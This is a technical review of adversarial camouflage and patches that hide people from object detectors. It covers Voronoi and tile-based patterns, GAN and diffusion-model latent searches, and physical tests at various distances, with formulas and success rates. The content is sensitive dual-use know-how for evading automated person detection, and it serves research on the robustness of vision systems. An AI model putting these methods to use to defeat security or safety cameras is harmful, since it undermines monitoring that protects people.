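Hu and colleagues wanted the ragged borders of digital camouflage, which consists of clusters of small squares. They added noise gᵢ to each colour's score and gave the pixel the colour with the highest value of log pᵢ + gᵢ. With ordinary random noise of the right kind, this picks each colour with probability pᵢ. They made part of the noise adjustable:

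$$g_i=-\log\big(-\log\big((1-\lambda)\,u_i^{\text{fix}}+\lambda\,u_i^{\text{train}}\big)\big)$$

Both values of u are between 0 and 1. The first is random and stays fixed, and the optimization chooses the second. At λ = 0, the optimization can only move the points, while at λ = 1 it can give any pixel any colour in the palette, however improbable. At λ = 0.7, if the fixed numbers for two colours are both 0.5, it can choose the less likely colour only where the other is less than about 12 times as likely.

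As Hu and colleagues raised λ, the success rate increased and the pattern looked less like camouflage. At λ = 1 it looked strange, and they settled on 0.7. A higher λ also lets individual pixels differ from their neighbours, so some of the extra success in digital tests could depend on fine detail that a camera would lose at a distance.

The choice of colours mattered much less. Patterns optimized for several different palettes all had digital success rates above 97% against Faster R-CNN.

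They then printed the pieces on fabric, had them sewn into clothes and filmed three people turning around three metres from a camera. The clothes hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in 86% of 192 frames. Random camouflage never hid the wearer, which shows that the shapes must be optimized. Camouflage optimized without simulating how the cloth stretches and moves succeeded in 19% of frames.

### Fixing the palette completely

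*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which only the points move and no pixel can change colour independently. Each pattern has 256 points on a 256 × 256 pixel grid. The optimization uses no smoothness or printability penalty, because the flat polygons already keep the pattern smooth and the palette contains only printable colours. The borders between polygons are almost hard. By the method's formula, if a pixel is one pixel-width closer to one point than to another, the nearer point supplies about 98% of the pixel's colour.

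The tests used computer-generated images of people wearing clothes covered in the pattern. With random patterns, the detector YOLOv10 had an average precision (AP) between 0.59 and 0.70, depending on the palette. Optimizing the patterns lowered the AP to between 0.26 and 0.29 for all five palettes. The woodland, desert and night colours were almost equally effective, which agrees with the results of Hu and colleagues.

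But recolouring a finished pattern in another palette removed nearly all of its effect. In a test of one pattern, changing a single colour weakened the attack by up to 0.17 AP. An attacker can therefore choose the colours freely before the optimization but must reproduce them fairly accurately afterwards. Dyes, fading and changing light could make that difficult, and the study includes no tests of printed patterns.

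### Why large flat regions suit both purposes

Camouflage looks like an ordinary print to people, and its large flat regions survive blur and resizing well. A bark texture looks equally ordinary, but the camera doesn't capture its grain.

The size of the polygons limits the distance at which the pattern remains visible. A square with 256 points has about 16 polygons across, so if it covers half a metre of cloth, each polygon is about 3 centimetres wide. In the earlier camera example, that is about four input pixels at 4 metres and less than one at 20 metres. Some neighbouring polygons share a colour and merge into larger blotches. A Voronoi polygon has six neighbours on average, so with four equally common colours in random order, one or two of them would match it. The optimization can enlarge these blotches by moving the points. Merging makes the pattern look less like a mosaic and more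 like camouflage, and it puts more of the contrast into shapes that remain visible from further away.

The 256-point patterns have far fewer regions than the roughly 1,000 that Bagley and colleagues' patches needed. They lowered AP only from 0.45 to between 0.39 and 0.42 when pasted onto people as ordinary patches, but worked much better when they covered the clothes and were optimized for that use. A larger printed area probably compensates for coarser shapes, much as a larger region helped AdvCam.

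### AdvTiles

A Voronoi point affects the shape of its whole polygon, so it gives little control over detail inside a region. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) instead builds camouflage from small square tiles in a fixed palette. Each tile has settings for the position and size of its coloured areas and for how sharp and wavy their borders are. The optimization adjusts these settings and chooses which tile goes in each place on the clothes.

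To make the tiles join, each edge has a label, and neighbouring edges should match, as in dominoes. The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{det}}+0.5\,L_{\text{edge}}+0.5\,L_{\text{div}}+0.3\,L_{\text{seam}}$$

L_edge penalizes mismatched labels, and L_div discourages repeated use of the same few tiles. L_seam averages the colour differences between adjacent pixels across a join. It acts as a total variation (TV) penalty on the joins alone, so it hides the grid without smoothing the rest of the camouflage.

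Wang and colleagues simulated the clothes on a 3D model of a person, varying the viewpoint, size, lighting and background. Against YOLOv5, AdvTiles had a digital success rate of 97.5%, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT and 12.8% for random camouflage. They attribute the improvement to the finer control that tiles give. However, they did not test AdvCaT's shapes with the rest of their method, so the simulation may account for part of the improvement.

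They also varied the size and number of tiles. Success was highest with tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and with a set of 76 tiles, and adding more tiles did not help. But what appears to be the same default setting scored 97.5% in the main comparison and about 94% and 92% in these two tests, so small differences between settings mean little. The main paper does not vary the weights of the appearance terms or report people's ratings, so it does not measure how much a more natural look lowers the success rate. In filmed tests, the printed clothes succeeded more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles.

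Camouflage shapes alone do not ensure success at a distance. In the simulated tests, AdvCaT's success rate fell from 65% at 3 metres to 29% at 9 metres, slightly below the 32% for random camouflage. The rate for AdvTiles fell from 96% to 61%. All three patterns consist of flat regions in a few colours, but at 9 metres only AdvTiles still did clearly better than random camouflage.

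## GAN and diffusion priors, 2019 to 2026

Using a camouflage palette or a reference picture to make a patch look ordinary requires someone to devise a rule first, which proved hard for eyeglasses. After their printed frames of 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, tried several ways to make the patterns resemble real eyewear. They started with solid-coloured frames and gradually changed the colour until the face-recognition model failed. They also used an evolutionary algorithm to generate symmetrical and repeating patterns, although real frames needn't be symmetrical. None of these attempts worked well. Smoothness penalties produced frames that fooled the model, but participants in a user study could tell them from real designs.

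They then replaced the rules with examples, using a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator mistakes its images for real ones, until the generated images resemble the real ones. According to the survey by Guesmi and colleagues, the training set was a large collection of pictures of real frames. The generator was also trained to produce frames that misled the face-recognition model. Attempts to impersonate a chosen person succeeded about 70% of the time on average, compared with 31% for the earlier method.

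In this design, the attack changes the generator itself. An adjustment that helps fool the face-recognition model can make the output less like real frames, and only the discriminator counteracts this. Most later work freezes a pretrained generator and searches its inputs.

### From pixels to a latent code

The list of numbers from which a generator G produces an image is the latent code z, so the patch is P = G(z). The attack minimizes its loss over z instead of over the pixels:

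$$\min_{z}\; L_{\text{det}}\big(G(z)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}\big(G(z)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |z_i|\le\tau$$

L_det is the detection loss, as in DAP and AdvART, and τ limits the size of every number in z. At each step, the program generates a patch, pastes it onto photographs of people and runs the detector. This gives the gradient for each pixel of the patch, and the chain rule carries it back to the code:

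$$\nabla_z L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_P L, \qquad z \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(z-\eta\,\nabla_z L,\,-\tau,\,\tau\big)$$

J gives how much each pixel changes when each number in z changes, and η is the step size. The clip function works as in UPC, but it applies to the numbers in z instead of the pixels.

Searching over a generator's input code restricts the attack far more than a TV penalty does. BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, makes a 128 by 128 pixel image from a code of 120 numbers and a class label such as "dog". An attack on the code can adjust only those 120 numbers, each of which alters the whole picture, whereas an attack on the pixels could set 49,152 colour values independently. A TV penalty discourages some patterns but rules out none, and it penalises soft clouds of magenta and green only lightly. A generator of dog pictures should produce such clouds from hardly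 any of the codes in the range it was trained on.

A generator can make a perturbation look natural without making it smooth, because a good generator also reproduces fine detail such as fur. Several of these methods therefore keep a TV term, usually with λ = 0.1, to discourage detail that a camera would lose.

The bound τ matters because a generator makes sensible pictures only from codes like those it was trained on. These are usually random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among 120 such draws, the largest is typically about 2.8 in absolute value. A code full of tens is far outside this range, and the generator may turn it into a distorted dog or no dog at all. Some of those distortions may be what misleads a detector. A small τ therefore keeps the search among pictures that the generator produces well, while a large τ gives the attack more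 freedom but makes the pictures less realistic.

### Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) established this approach for person detection with NAP (*Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*). They kept BigGAN frozen with its label set to "dog" and searched for codes that generated patches capable of hiding people from six detectors.

To show the effect of the bound, Hu and colleagues generated five patches whose codes had different largest values and asked ten people to rank them. As the largest value rose, the patches generally looked less natural and hid people better. They think this trade-off is inevitable because a detector trained on many photographs has already learned to ignore natural variations, so the closer a patch comes to a natural picture, the better the detector can handle it.

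NAP's default bound, τ = 50, was about 18 times the largest number in a typical code, so it excluded very little. How natural a NAP patch looks must therefore depend mostly on how far the search moves from its random starting code.

That starting code also affects how well the attack works. The main paper's dog patch reduced the mAP of YOLOv4-tiny to 8.7%, on the same scale as DAP's results. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) repeats the experiment from three starting codes and gives an average mAP of 15%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. It also reports results for patches that were rotated, blurred or otherwise changed, with and without the same change during optimization.

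| Change to the patch in the test | mAP, change not used in optimization | mAP, change used in optimization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | n/a |
| Creases | 17.2% | 17.8% |
| Rotation in the image plane | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Blur | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Turning away from the camera | 32.5% | 30.8% |
| Shifted position | 34.8% | 34.5% |
| Partly covered | 38.6% | 30.5% |

Blur weakened the patches by only about 5 points, even when they had been optimized without it. This suggests that the patches worked mainly through coarse shapes, although the strength of the blur is not stated. Shifting or turning the patches weakened them much more, which is consistent with Yuan and Zhang's finding that geometric changes matter most at short range.

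EOT helped less than expected. For every change except partial covering, including it in the optimization improved the result by at most 2 points, less than the typical spread between starting codes. Simulating blur or covering often made the optimization unstable and the patches unrealistic, so Hu and colleagues left both out of their other experiments. In the main paper's test with all the changes at once, the detector's mAP was 60% with a patch optimized for them and 63% with one optimized without them. Hu and colleagues suspect that BigGAN's latent space is too limited to contain a patch that withstands all the changes. This is plausible, because Athalye and colleagues had found that a wider range of views requires a larger perturbation, and a generator with a fixed label leaves little room for a larger one.

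The subject of the picture also mattered. A peacock patch optimized against YOLOv4-tiny reduced that detector's mAP to 25%. A penguin patch reduced it to 19%, even though Hu and colleagues had optimized the penguin against YOLOv3-tiny. They also tried a StyleGAN2 generator trained on anime faces. Its codes have 512 numbers, over four times as many as BigGAN's, but its three patches left mAPs between 34% and 40%. The kinds of image a generator can make evidently matter more than the number of values the attacker can adjust.

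In a physical test, one person wore a dog patch on a T-shirt about two metres from a camera. YOLOv4-tiny still detected the wearer in 24% to 38% of frames in three indoor settings, and in about 44% on a balcony and on grass. In a supplementary test, the wearer turned their body, which raised the detection rate outdoors to 82%.

### What freezing the generator does

Doan, Xue and colleagues used the same idea to attack image classifiers in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*. They trained a small GAN on 945 pictures of flowers from the web and searched its outputs for a flower that would make a classifier give one chosen label to any photograph containing it. Their program cuts away the background, so the patch is flower-shaped instead of square.

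The search keeps the code in a sensible range without a fixed limit. It starts from a random code, changes each number by 0.01 per step for 20 steps, and starts again from a new random code if it has not succeeded. No number therefore moves more than 0.2 from its starting value, which the generator might have received in training. This restriction is much tighter than NAP's, but the repeated starts make up for it because each one tries a different flower.

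Doan and colleagues used only 100 photographs to find flowers, covering 10% to 20% of the image, that produced the chosen label for 94% to 95% of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Ordinary flower pictures of a similar size did not have this effect, though they raised the share of wrong answers of any kind from 21% to 30% on a set of 1,000 images. The printed flowers reportedly worked in more than 90% of video frames, under varied lighting and against varied backgrounds.

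A further experiment also allowed the attack to change the generator's weights. The patches became noisy patterns that no longer looked like flowers, but they could be much smaller. Against the classifier VGG-16, they succeeded nearly every time when they covered about 5% of the image, whereas the natural-looking flower patches had to cover more than 10% to be highly effective. Against Inception-v3, patches covering 2% of the image succeeded 98% of the time on average over 14 chosen labels.

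Both versions used the same network architecture, so the natural look must come from the trained weights. If those weights can change freely, the only remaining constraint is the tendency of any small convolutional network to produce smooth images, which is not enough to make a picture look like a flower. The 2018 eyeglass study falls between the two versions, because its generator's weights changed but a discriminator kept the output close to real eyeglass frames. Doan and colleagues still describe the generated frames as noisy.

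### Searching without gradients

All these attacks needed access to the model's internals. In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) searched BigGAN's latent space using only the detector's boxes and confidence scores. Their method tries n slightly different versions of the code and estimates the gradient from the losses:

$$\hat{g}=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

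Each ε is a list of random numbers, and σ sets how far the trial codes lie from z. The search gives a large weight to directions that raised the loss, then moves the opposite way.

The quality of such an estimate depends heavily on the number of values being searched. Suppose the loss is nearly linear over these small changes and the program subtracts its average first. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then roughly

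$$\cos\theta\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d}}$$

With 110 trials and BigGAN's 120 latent values, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.7, so the estimate points in roughly the right direction. A patch of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and the same number of trials gives a cosine of about 0.02, barely better than a random guess.

Lapid and colleagues compared their search with NES, which makes a similar estimate directly on the pixels, and with random guesses in the latent space. The budget was 110,000 queries, counting each trial patch as one query even if the program tests it on many photographs. The table gives the lowest AP each search reached.

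| Search | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100.0% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Gradient estimate on pixels | 77.7% | 77.9% | 71.8% |
| Random search in latent space | 68.2% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| Gradient estimate in latent space | 23.2% | 16.3% | 28.6% |

On pixels, the estimate did about as well as a random search, so it helped very little. It became effective in the latent space, much as restricting the search to a block of low frequencies had reduced the number of queries Guo and colleagues needed.

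The bound of τ = 10 was too loose to keep the patches recognizable, and they often turned into abstract shapes even though BigGAN's class label was fixed. Lapid and colleagues therefore added a term from the classifier ResNet-50 that favors patches that resemble their class.

The paper states that giving this term more weight improved the attack, but in its main results more weight made the attack weaker. Doubling the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the lowest AP on all five detectors, by between 2 and 6 points. Other settings had larger effects. On Tiny-YOLOv4, changing the number of trials per step from 50 to 70 lowered AP from 31% to 16%. All the tests were digital, so they do not show whether these patches would work in front of a camera.

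### Mode collapse

A GAN's generator may end up producing little besides a few convincing images that always fool the discriminator, a failure called mode collapse. Many latent codes then lead to nearly the same picture, so an attacker searching them has fewer distinct candidates than the size of the latent space suggests. A generator trained on 945 flowers would seem especially prone to mode collapse. Doan and colleagues trained theirs with a loss function known for making GAN training more stable.

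*Diffusion to Confusion*, by Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), gives mode collapse as a reason to replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which it describes as free of the problem. But the paper does not measure how varied either generator's images are, or whether a lack of variety weakens an attack. Mode collapse could explain NAP's trouble with combined transformations, but the fixed label or the small code could explain it equally well.

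### How gradients pass through a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, a program mixes a clean picture x₀ with random noise ε:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

The value of ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises from 0 to its maximum, T. A neural network takes the mixture as input and is trained to predict the noise in it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the predicted noise. A text prompt can steer every prediction. Stable Diffusion, the model used in most of this work, runs this process on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

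One way of running these steps, called DDIM, adds no new randomness along the way. The finished patch is then a fixed function of the starting noise and the prompt, just as a GAN's output is a fixed function of its code. If J with subscript t describes how the result of denoising step t depends on its input, and J with subscript D does the same for the decoder, the gradient for the starting noise z_T is

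$$\nabla_{z_T}L = J_T^{\top}\cdots J_2^{\top}\,J_1^{\top}\,J_D^{\top}\,\nabla_P L$$

The detector's gradient passes back through the decoder and then through each denoising step. The prompt is an input to every step, so its gradient is the sum of the contributions from all of them. Computing this gradient requires storing or recomputing the intermediate results of the whole chain, so searching a diffusion model takes much more memory or computation than searching a GAN, which needs a single pass.

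### Adding noise and removing it again

Lin and colleagues shortened the denoising chain to three steps. Their method, DM-NAP, first generates an ordinary picture from a prompt, such as one of a Pomeranian. In each iteration of the attack, the program adds noise to this picture up to about half the maximum level, removes the noise in three steps under the same prompt, and pastes the result onto photographs of people. It then backpropagates the detector's gradient through the three steps to update the stored picture.

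They recommend adding noise at a level between 0.4T and 0.6T. Below about 0.3T, the pictures resembled NAP's and looked worse. Above about 0.7T, the gradient faded and the attack had little influence on the result.

The upper limit follows from the mixing formula. The stored picture is scaled by √ᾱ before noise is added, and the gradient shrinks by the same factor during backpropagation. In Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, this factor is about 0.77 at 0.3T, 0.53 at 0.5T, 0.29 at 0.7T and 0.07 at the maximum, where the model generates a practically new picture each time.

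Lin and colleagues attribute the benefit of moderate noise to the wider choice of search directions it provides. Moderate noise may also favour coarse patterns. Noise masks fine detail first, because natural images have little energy at high frequencies. The denoising network then regenerates that detail differently each time, because the noise is new. The optimization can't rely on detail that keeps changing, so it should favour the coarse structure that survives, much as EOT does with simulated distance. The paper doesn't compare the spectra of patches made at different noise levels, which would be an easy way to test this.

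The prompt kept the patch looking natural with almost no loss of attack strength. When Lin and colleagues dropped it after generating the first picture, the patch stopped looking natural, while the mAP of YOLOv4-tiny was 8.2%, compared with 8.5% with the prompt. The unnatural patterns were therefore unnecessary for the attack here and appeared only because nothing prevented them. This result is more encouraging for attackers than NAP's ranking of five patches, though it rests on one patch of each kind.

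On a printed T-shirt about two metres from the camera, the mAP was 23% both indoors and outdoors.

Two methods from 2024 keep the prompt fixed and limit the change in other ways. AdvLogo changes the spatial frequencies of the latent code, to reduce the damage to image quality. Yan, Zou and colleagues object in *Diff-NAT* that AdvLogo still searches within a single subject, because its prompt never changes. DiffPatch starts from a user-supplied picture. It first finds the noise that would lead the diffusion model back to that picture, then starts the search from a partly noisy version of the picture instead of from pure noise, so the subject and layout stay recognizable. It also accepts a mask, so the patch can have any outline. The earlier DAP also kept the patch close to a chosen picture, but it measured closeness by the difference between pixels, while DiffPatch relies on the diffusion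 model for this.

### Letting the subject change

Diff-NAT, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, lets the subject of the image change during the search. The search begins with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog". Stable Diffusion converts each word of the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, and Yan and colleagues adjust only the embedding for "dog". Because embeddings can take values that match no word, the subject can change gradually from a dog towards another animal, or into something in between.

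The method alternates between this search and a search over the starting noise, in blocks of 15 and 200 rounds respectively. Changing the embedding moves the patch from one kind of subject to another, and changing the noise varies the picture within a kind. The update for the noise is

$$z_T \leftarrow \kappa\big(z_T-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$$

where g is a running total of recent gradients and κ limits the result to a range of ±0.2. Taken literally, this formula would cut off about 84% of the values in a normal random draw and leave the model with far too little noise to work from. The limit presumably applies to the change from the starting noise. If so, it is as tight as the one in the flower experiments.

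Yan and colleagues tested the parts separately by optimizing patches against YOLOv3. They then fixed the prompt and tried four different ones, at a higher resolution.

| What the attack could change | Prompt | Patch size in pixels | AP of YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Dog | 256 × 256 | 56.53% |
| Embedding of "dog" | Dog | 256 × 256 | 32.97% |
| Both | Dog | 256 × 256 | 22.87% |
| Starting noise | Dog | 512 × 512 | 24.24% |
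| Starting noise | Astronaut riding a horse | 512 × 512 | 25.35% |
| Starting noise | Cat on a windowsill | 512 × 512 | 53.88% |
| Starting noise | Field of sunflowers | 512 × 512 | 60.11% |

At 256 pixels, changing the embedding had a far greater effect than changing the noise, although an embedding in this version of Stable Diffusion has only 768 values and the noise for a picture of that size has 4,096. As with NAP's anime faces, the range of pictures the attack can produce seems to matter more than the number of values it can adjust. The tight limit on the noise probably widened the gap, since it keeps the patch close to the first dog the model drew.

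The results at 512 pixels make it harder to say how much the embedding contributes. At that size, searching over the noise alone lowered AP to 24.24%, almost as low as the full method at 256. The extra pixels themselves can hardly be the reason, because a patch on a person usually covers far fewer than 512 pixels of a detector's input, and resizing discards the extra detail. Yan and colleagues point out that diffusion models work better at 512 pixels. The noise search may therefore have failed at 256 mainly because the model was working at an unsuitable size. They do not report the full method's result at 512, which would show whether changing the subject still helps when the model works well.

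The choice of prompt made a difference of 36 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, although each prompt has only one result and NAP's experiments showed that the starting code alone can shift the outcome by several points. No obvious rule explains which prompts work best. The dog and the astronaut worked about equally well, but the cat did much worse than the dog, as it had with DAP's reference pictures. In DM-NAP's tests on YOLOv4-tiny, however, a car and a dog gave almost the same result. The first picture may matter less in that method because it puts no fixed limit on how far the picture can move.

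Yan and colleagues conclude that a prompt chosen by hand can limit the search to subjects that work badly, and that the attack should choose the subject itself. This gives the user less control over the image. Someone who wants a dog on a T-shirt may get a bird, whereas DAP or DiffPatch would keep the dog.

Diff-NAT also relies on the generator more than the earlier methods do. Its loss contains only the detector's scores, with no TV term, and the paper describes no simulated blur or change of viewpoint. Any coarseness in the patches must therefore come from the natural pictures that the model imitates and from the shrinking of each patch when the program pastes it onto a person. Yan and colleagues printed patches 40 centimetres square and show photographs in which four detectors miss the people carrying them, but they give no success rates for these prints.

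## Tests over distance and scale, 2022 to 2026

Most of the printed patches described so far were tested two or three metres from the camera, which can still resolve fairly fine patterns at that distance. If coarse patterns work better because they withstand blur and shrinking, their advantage should grow as the patch gets smaller in the image. From 2022, several groups tested patches on people who appeared at different sizes in digital images, and at different distances from a physical camera.

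### Small figures in digital images

Lei and colleagues were concerned that software shrinks a patch before pasting it onto a person, and shrinks it most for small figures. Their patches were 950 pixels wide, while the detector's input was 612. They classed figures less than 184 pixels tall as small, so even a patch as tall as one of these figures would have to shrink more than fivefold.

Their learned frequency weights change the patch P as follows:

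$$P'=\mathcal{Y}^{-1}\Big(\mathrm{FFT}^{-1}\big(\theta\odot\mathrm{FFT}(\mathcal{Y}(P))\big)\Big)$$

Here 𝒴 converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, FFT is the Fourier transform, and θ is the set of weights. The optimization adjusts θ together with the pixels. No term in the loss directly favours low frequencies, so the weights should favour them only if those frequencies lower the detector's scores more reliably after shrinking.

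The table compares success rates without and with the weights. Lei and colleagues optimized a separate patch for each detector.

| Detector | Small figures | Medium figures | Large figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.0% → 87.2% | 92.5% → 96.4% | 97.0% → 96.8% |
| RetinaNet | 73.0% → 75.6% | 80.9% → 85.9% | 90.1% → 90.4% |
| YOLOv4 | 53.3% → 57.1% | 56.1% → 62.2% | 70.5% → 70.4% |

On all three detectors, the weights helped hide small and medium figures but made no real difference for large ones, as would be expected if shrinking is the problem. The gains were modest, and small figures remained the hardest to hide.

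The weights may not account for the whole gain, because Lei and colleagues also changed the total variation (TV) penalty to compare each pixel with all eight of its neighbours instead of two. When they applied the weights directly to red, green and blue, the overall success rate against YOLOv3 was 85.3%, lower than the 91% they got without weights. They tested only digital images, shrunk by software.

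### A simulated camera with 15 settings

Cheng and colleagues tested patches in front of a camera over a much wider range of distances. They argue that earlier methods fail at long range because they simulate distance only by shrinking the patch, and so optimize for an image that no camera would record. Their simulation starts with a close-range picture and applies haze, lens blur, sensor averaging and the camera's image filters in turn. Of its 15 fitted values, five describe the air and the camera's colour response, two set the blur, and the rest control filters such as contrast, sharpening and colour temperature.

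Fitting the blur by gradient descent requires a width that can change smoothly. The simulation therefore averages over the pixels whose offsets i and j from the centre satisfy

$$\big(|i|^n+|j|^n\big)^{1/n}<\frac{\gamma}{2}$$

with weights that fall off gradually at the border instead of stopping abruptly. Setting n = 2 gives a disc, which imitates the anti-aliasing filter. A very large n gives a square, which imitates a sensor cell. The fitted value γ is the width.

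During optimization, the program pastes the patch onto a picture of a person at about 4 metres and cuts out the figure. It then simulates how the figure would look at seven distances between 4 and 40 metres and places each version on a new background. It randomly varies the haze, the sky colour and the fitted camera values, so the method is a form of expectation over transformation (EOT) with more realistic transformations.

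### Coarse shapes for long range, fine texture for short range

A more accurate simulation revealed a conflict between working well close up and working well far away. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the best coarse shapes differ between the two distances, which would explain why their first two patches each worked better at one end of the range.

Their remedy is to reserve the coarse structure for long range. In the first stage, the optimization uses more distant views and settles the broad layout. In the second stage, it uses more close views and adds a penalty for changing that layout:

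$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\sum_b \sigma_b\,\big\|B_b(P_1)-B_b(P)\big\|_2$$

P₁ is the patch from the first stage, P is the patch under adjustment, and B_b is a Gaussian blur of a given width. Blurring both patches removes their fine texture, so the penalty does not restrict changes to that texture. Wider blurs have larger weights σ, which protects the coarsest shapes most.

The program also pastes smaller pieces of the patch onto people in close views, so that each close view affects only part of the pattern and has little influence on the overall layout. Without the smaller pieces, the average success rate in digital tests fell from 73% to 66%.

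In the physical tests, people held printed patches at 3.5, 6, 12, 18, 24, 32 and 41 metres. Cheng and colleagues ran three trials with different people in different places, taking about 30 pictures at each distance. The table gives the average success rate against YOLOv5 across the seven distances.

| Patch | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera simulation and separate treatment of coarse and fine structure | 74% |
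| Camera simulation alone | 65% |
| Neither | 22% |
| T-SEA | 42% |
| NAP, the dog patch from a GAN | 19% |
| Older T-shirt method | 22% |
| Same, with colour and noise changes 3 times larger | 10% |
| Same, with colour and noise changes 10 times larger | 8% |

The simulation accounts for most of the improvement. Cheng and colleagues did not try stronger blur or resizing in ordinary EOT, so the last two rows do not show that it must fail at long range.

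The full method's success rate did not depend much on which phone took the pictures. It was 68% and 72% with two other phones.

### Weakest close to the camera

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test at eight more distances to check that the patch also worked between the distances tested earlier. The results include two controls.

| Distance | Optimized patch | Random pattern | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
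| 5 m | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 m | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 m | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 m | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| 38 m | 73% | 1% | 2% |
| 45 m | 65% | 20% | 29% |
| 50 m | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The reported average of 76% includes results at 50 metres, where the detector missed nearly everyone even without a patch. The average is about 74% over the first six distances, where the detector rarely missed an unpatched person.

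The patch worked far better at 15 to 28 metres than at 5 or 9, although patches usually work less well as distance increases. This may be because the first stage optimized the coarse layout mainly for distant views, and the fine texture cannot fully correct it for close ones. People may also be harder to hide close up, where their faces, hands and outlines are clearer. The controls cannot distinguish between these explanations because, without the optimized patch, the detector found everyone at 5, 9, 15 and 21 metres.

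Shirts and trousers with a pattern made by the same method hid the wearer from YOLOv5 in 76% of pictures from the front and back and 61% from the side. Clothes made by an earlier method, which also covered the whole body, succeeded 37% of the time from the front and back.

Coarse shapes have a drawback, because the detector identified some of them as small people. Cheng and colleagues normally count a person as found only if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box is at least 50% of the total area they cover. When they dropped this requirement, the attack's success rate against YOLOv5 fell from 76% to 38%, because the detector had drawn boxes around the figures in the pattern. An alarm that responds to any box would still have gone off. Clothes optimized against two other detectors contained shapes like doughnuts and teddy bears' noses, and their success rates fell by only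 3 and 6 percentage points.

### Smooth patches that fade within four metres

Some patches lose most of their effect at much shorter distances. *AdvReal* (2025) describes tests in which people wore clothes printed with one of several patches, six copies on the top and eight on the trousers. Each patch was photographed 111 times, which works out to about 37 photographs per distance. In good light, the success rates against YOLOv5 were as follows.

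| Patch | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 81% | 35% | 27% |
| T-shirt method | 81% | 73% | 8% |
| NAP | 65% | 14% | 0% |
| T-SEA | 84% | 94% | 81% |
| AdvReal, optimized on YOLOv2 | 81% | 93% | 97% |

When the distance increased from 2 to 4 metres, which halves the size of each patch in the image, AdvPatch lost two-thirds of its success rate and NAP lost all of it. AdvPatch and the AdvReal patch both have a TV penalty in their loss, so the penalty does not guarantee that a patch will remain effective after even a short increase in distance.

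The main difference is probably in the simulated views. AdvReal's optimization includes 3D models of clothed people, with folds in the cloth and changing light, at 1 to 4 metres from the camera, a range that covers all three test distances. *AdvReal* attributes the steady success rate to an effect on a "macro scale" that needs little resolution. That may be right, but the paper does not test it by measuring the frequencies in the patch or filtering out its fine detail.

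The trend was also less steady in poor light, where the same AdvReal patch succeeded in 94% of pictures at 2 and 3 metres but only 34% at 4 metres, while T-SEA reached 98% at 4 metres. T-SEA's results vary widely between studies. In the six-camera test by Wei and colleagues, a single printed T-SEA patch almost never hid anyone. Fourteen copies on the clothes evidently make a large difference, since they cover more of the body and some stay visible from most angles.

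A broader comparison suggests that patches usually become less effective with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 types of patch and found that the detector's average precision (AP) rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to 9 metres. But at very short range, a patch can become more effective as distance increases. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a printed patch 24 centimetres wide worked better at 1 and 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres.

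Distances in metres are hard to compare across such tests because the patches differ in size. A 24-centimetre patch at 1.5 metres appears as large in the image as a half-metre patch at about 3 metres. The paper classes 1.5 metres as far range, but adjusted for patch size, its longest test distance is shorter than the shortest used by Cheng and colleagues.

### Flat regions inside the optimization

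The flat regions in the patches by Bagley and colleagues are superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A standard algorithm called SLIC forms the groups by assigning each pixel to the nearest group centre, where distance combines position and colour:

$$D=\sqrt{\omega D_s^2+D_c^2}$$

D_s is the distance in position, D_c is the difference in colour, and ω sets the balance between them. The program then gives every pixel in a group the group's average colour.

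Earlier attacks ran this step once, before the optimization, which fixed the shapes of the regions. Bagley and colleagues repeat it at every step and pass the gradient back through it. If S is a group containing |S| pixels, each pixel i in the group receives the average gradient:

$$\nabla_{c_i}L=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\nabla_{\hat c_k}L$$

where c is a pixel's colour before averaging and ĉ its colour afterwards. In a group of four pixels with gradients of 3, −1, 2 and 0, each receives 1. Fine differences within a group therefore get no gradient. The borders can still move, because a pixel whose colour has changed may join a neighbouring group when SLIC runs again.

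They pasted the patches onto photographs of people and measured the AP of YOLOv2, counting its detections without a patch as correct.

| Patch | AP of YOLOv2 |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 92.23% |
| AdvPatch method without the printability score | 44.60% |
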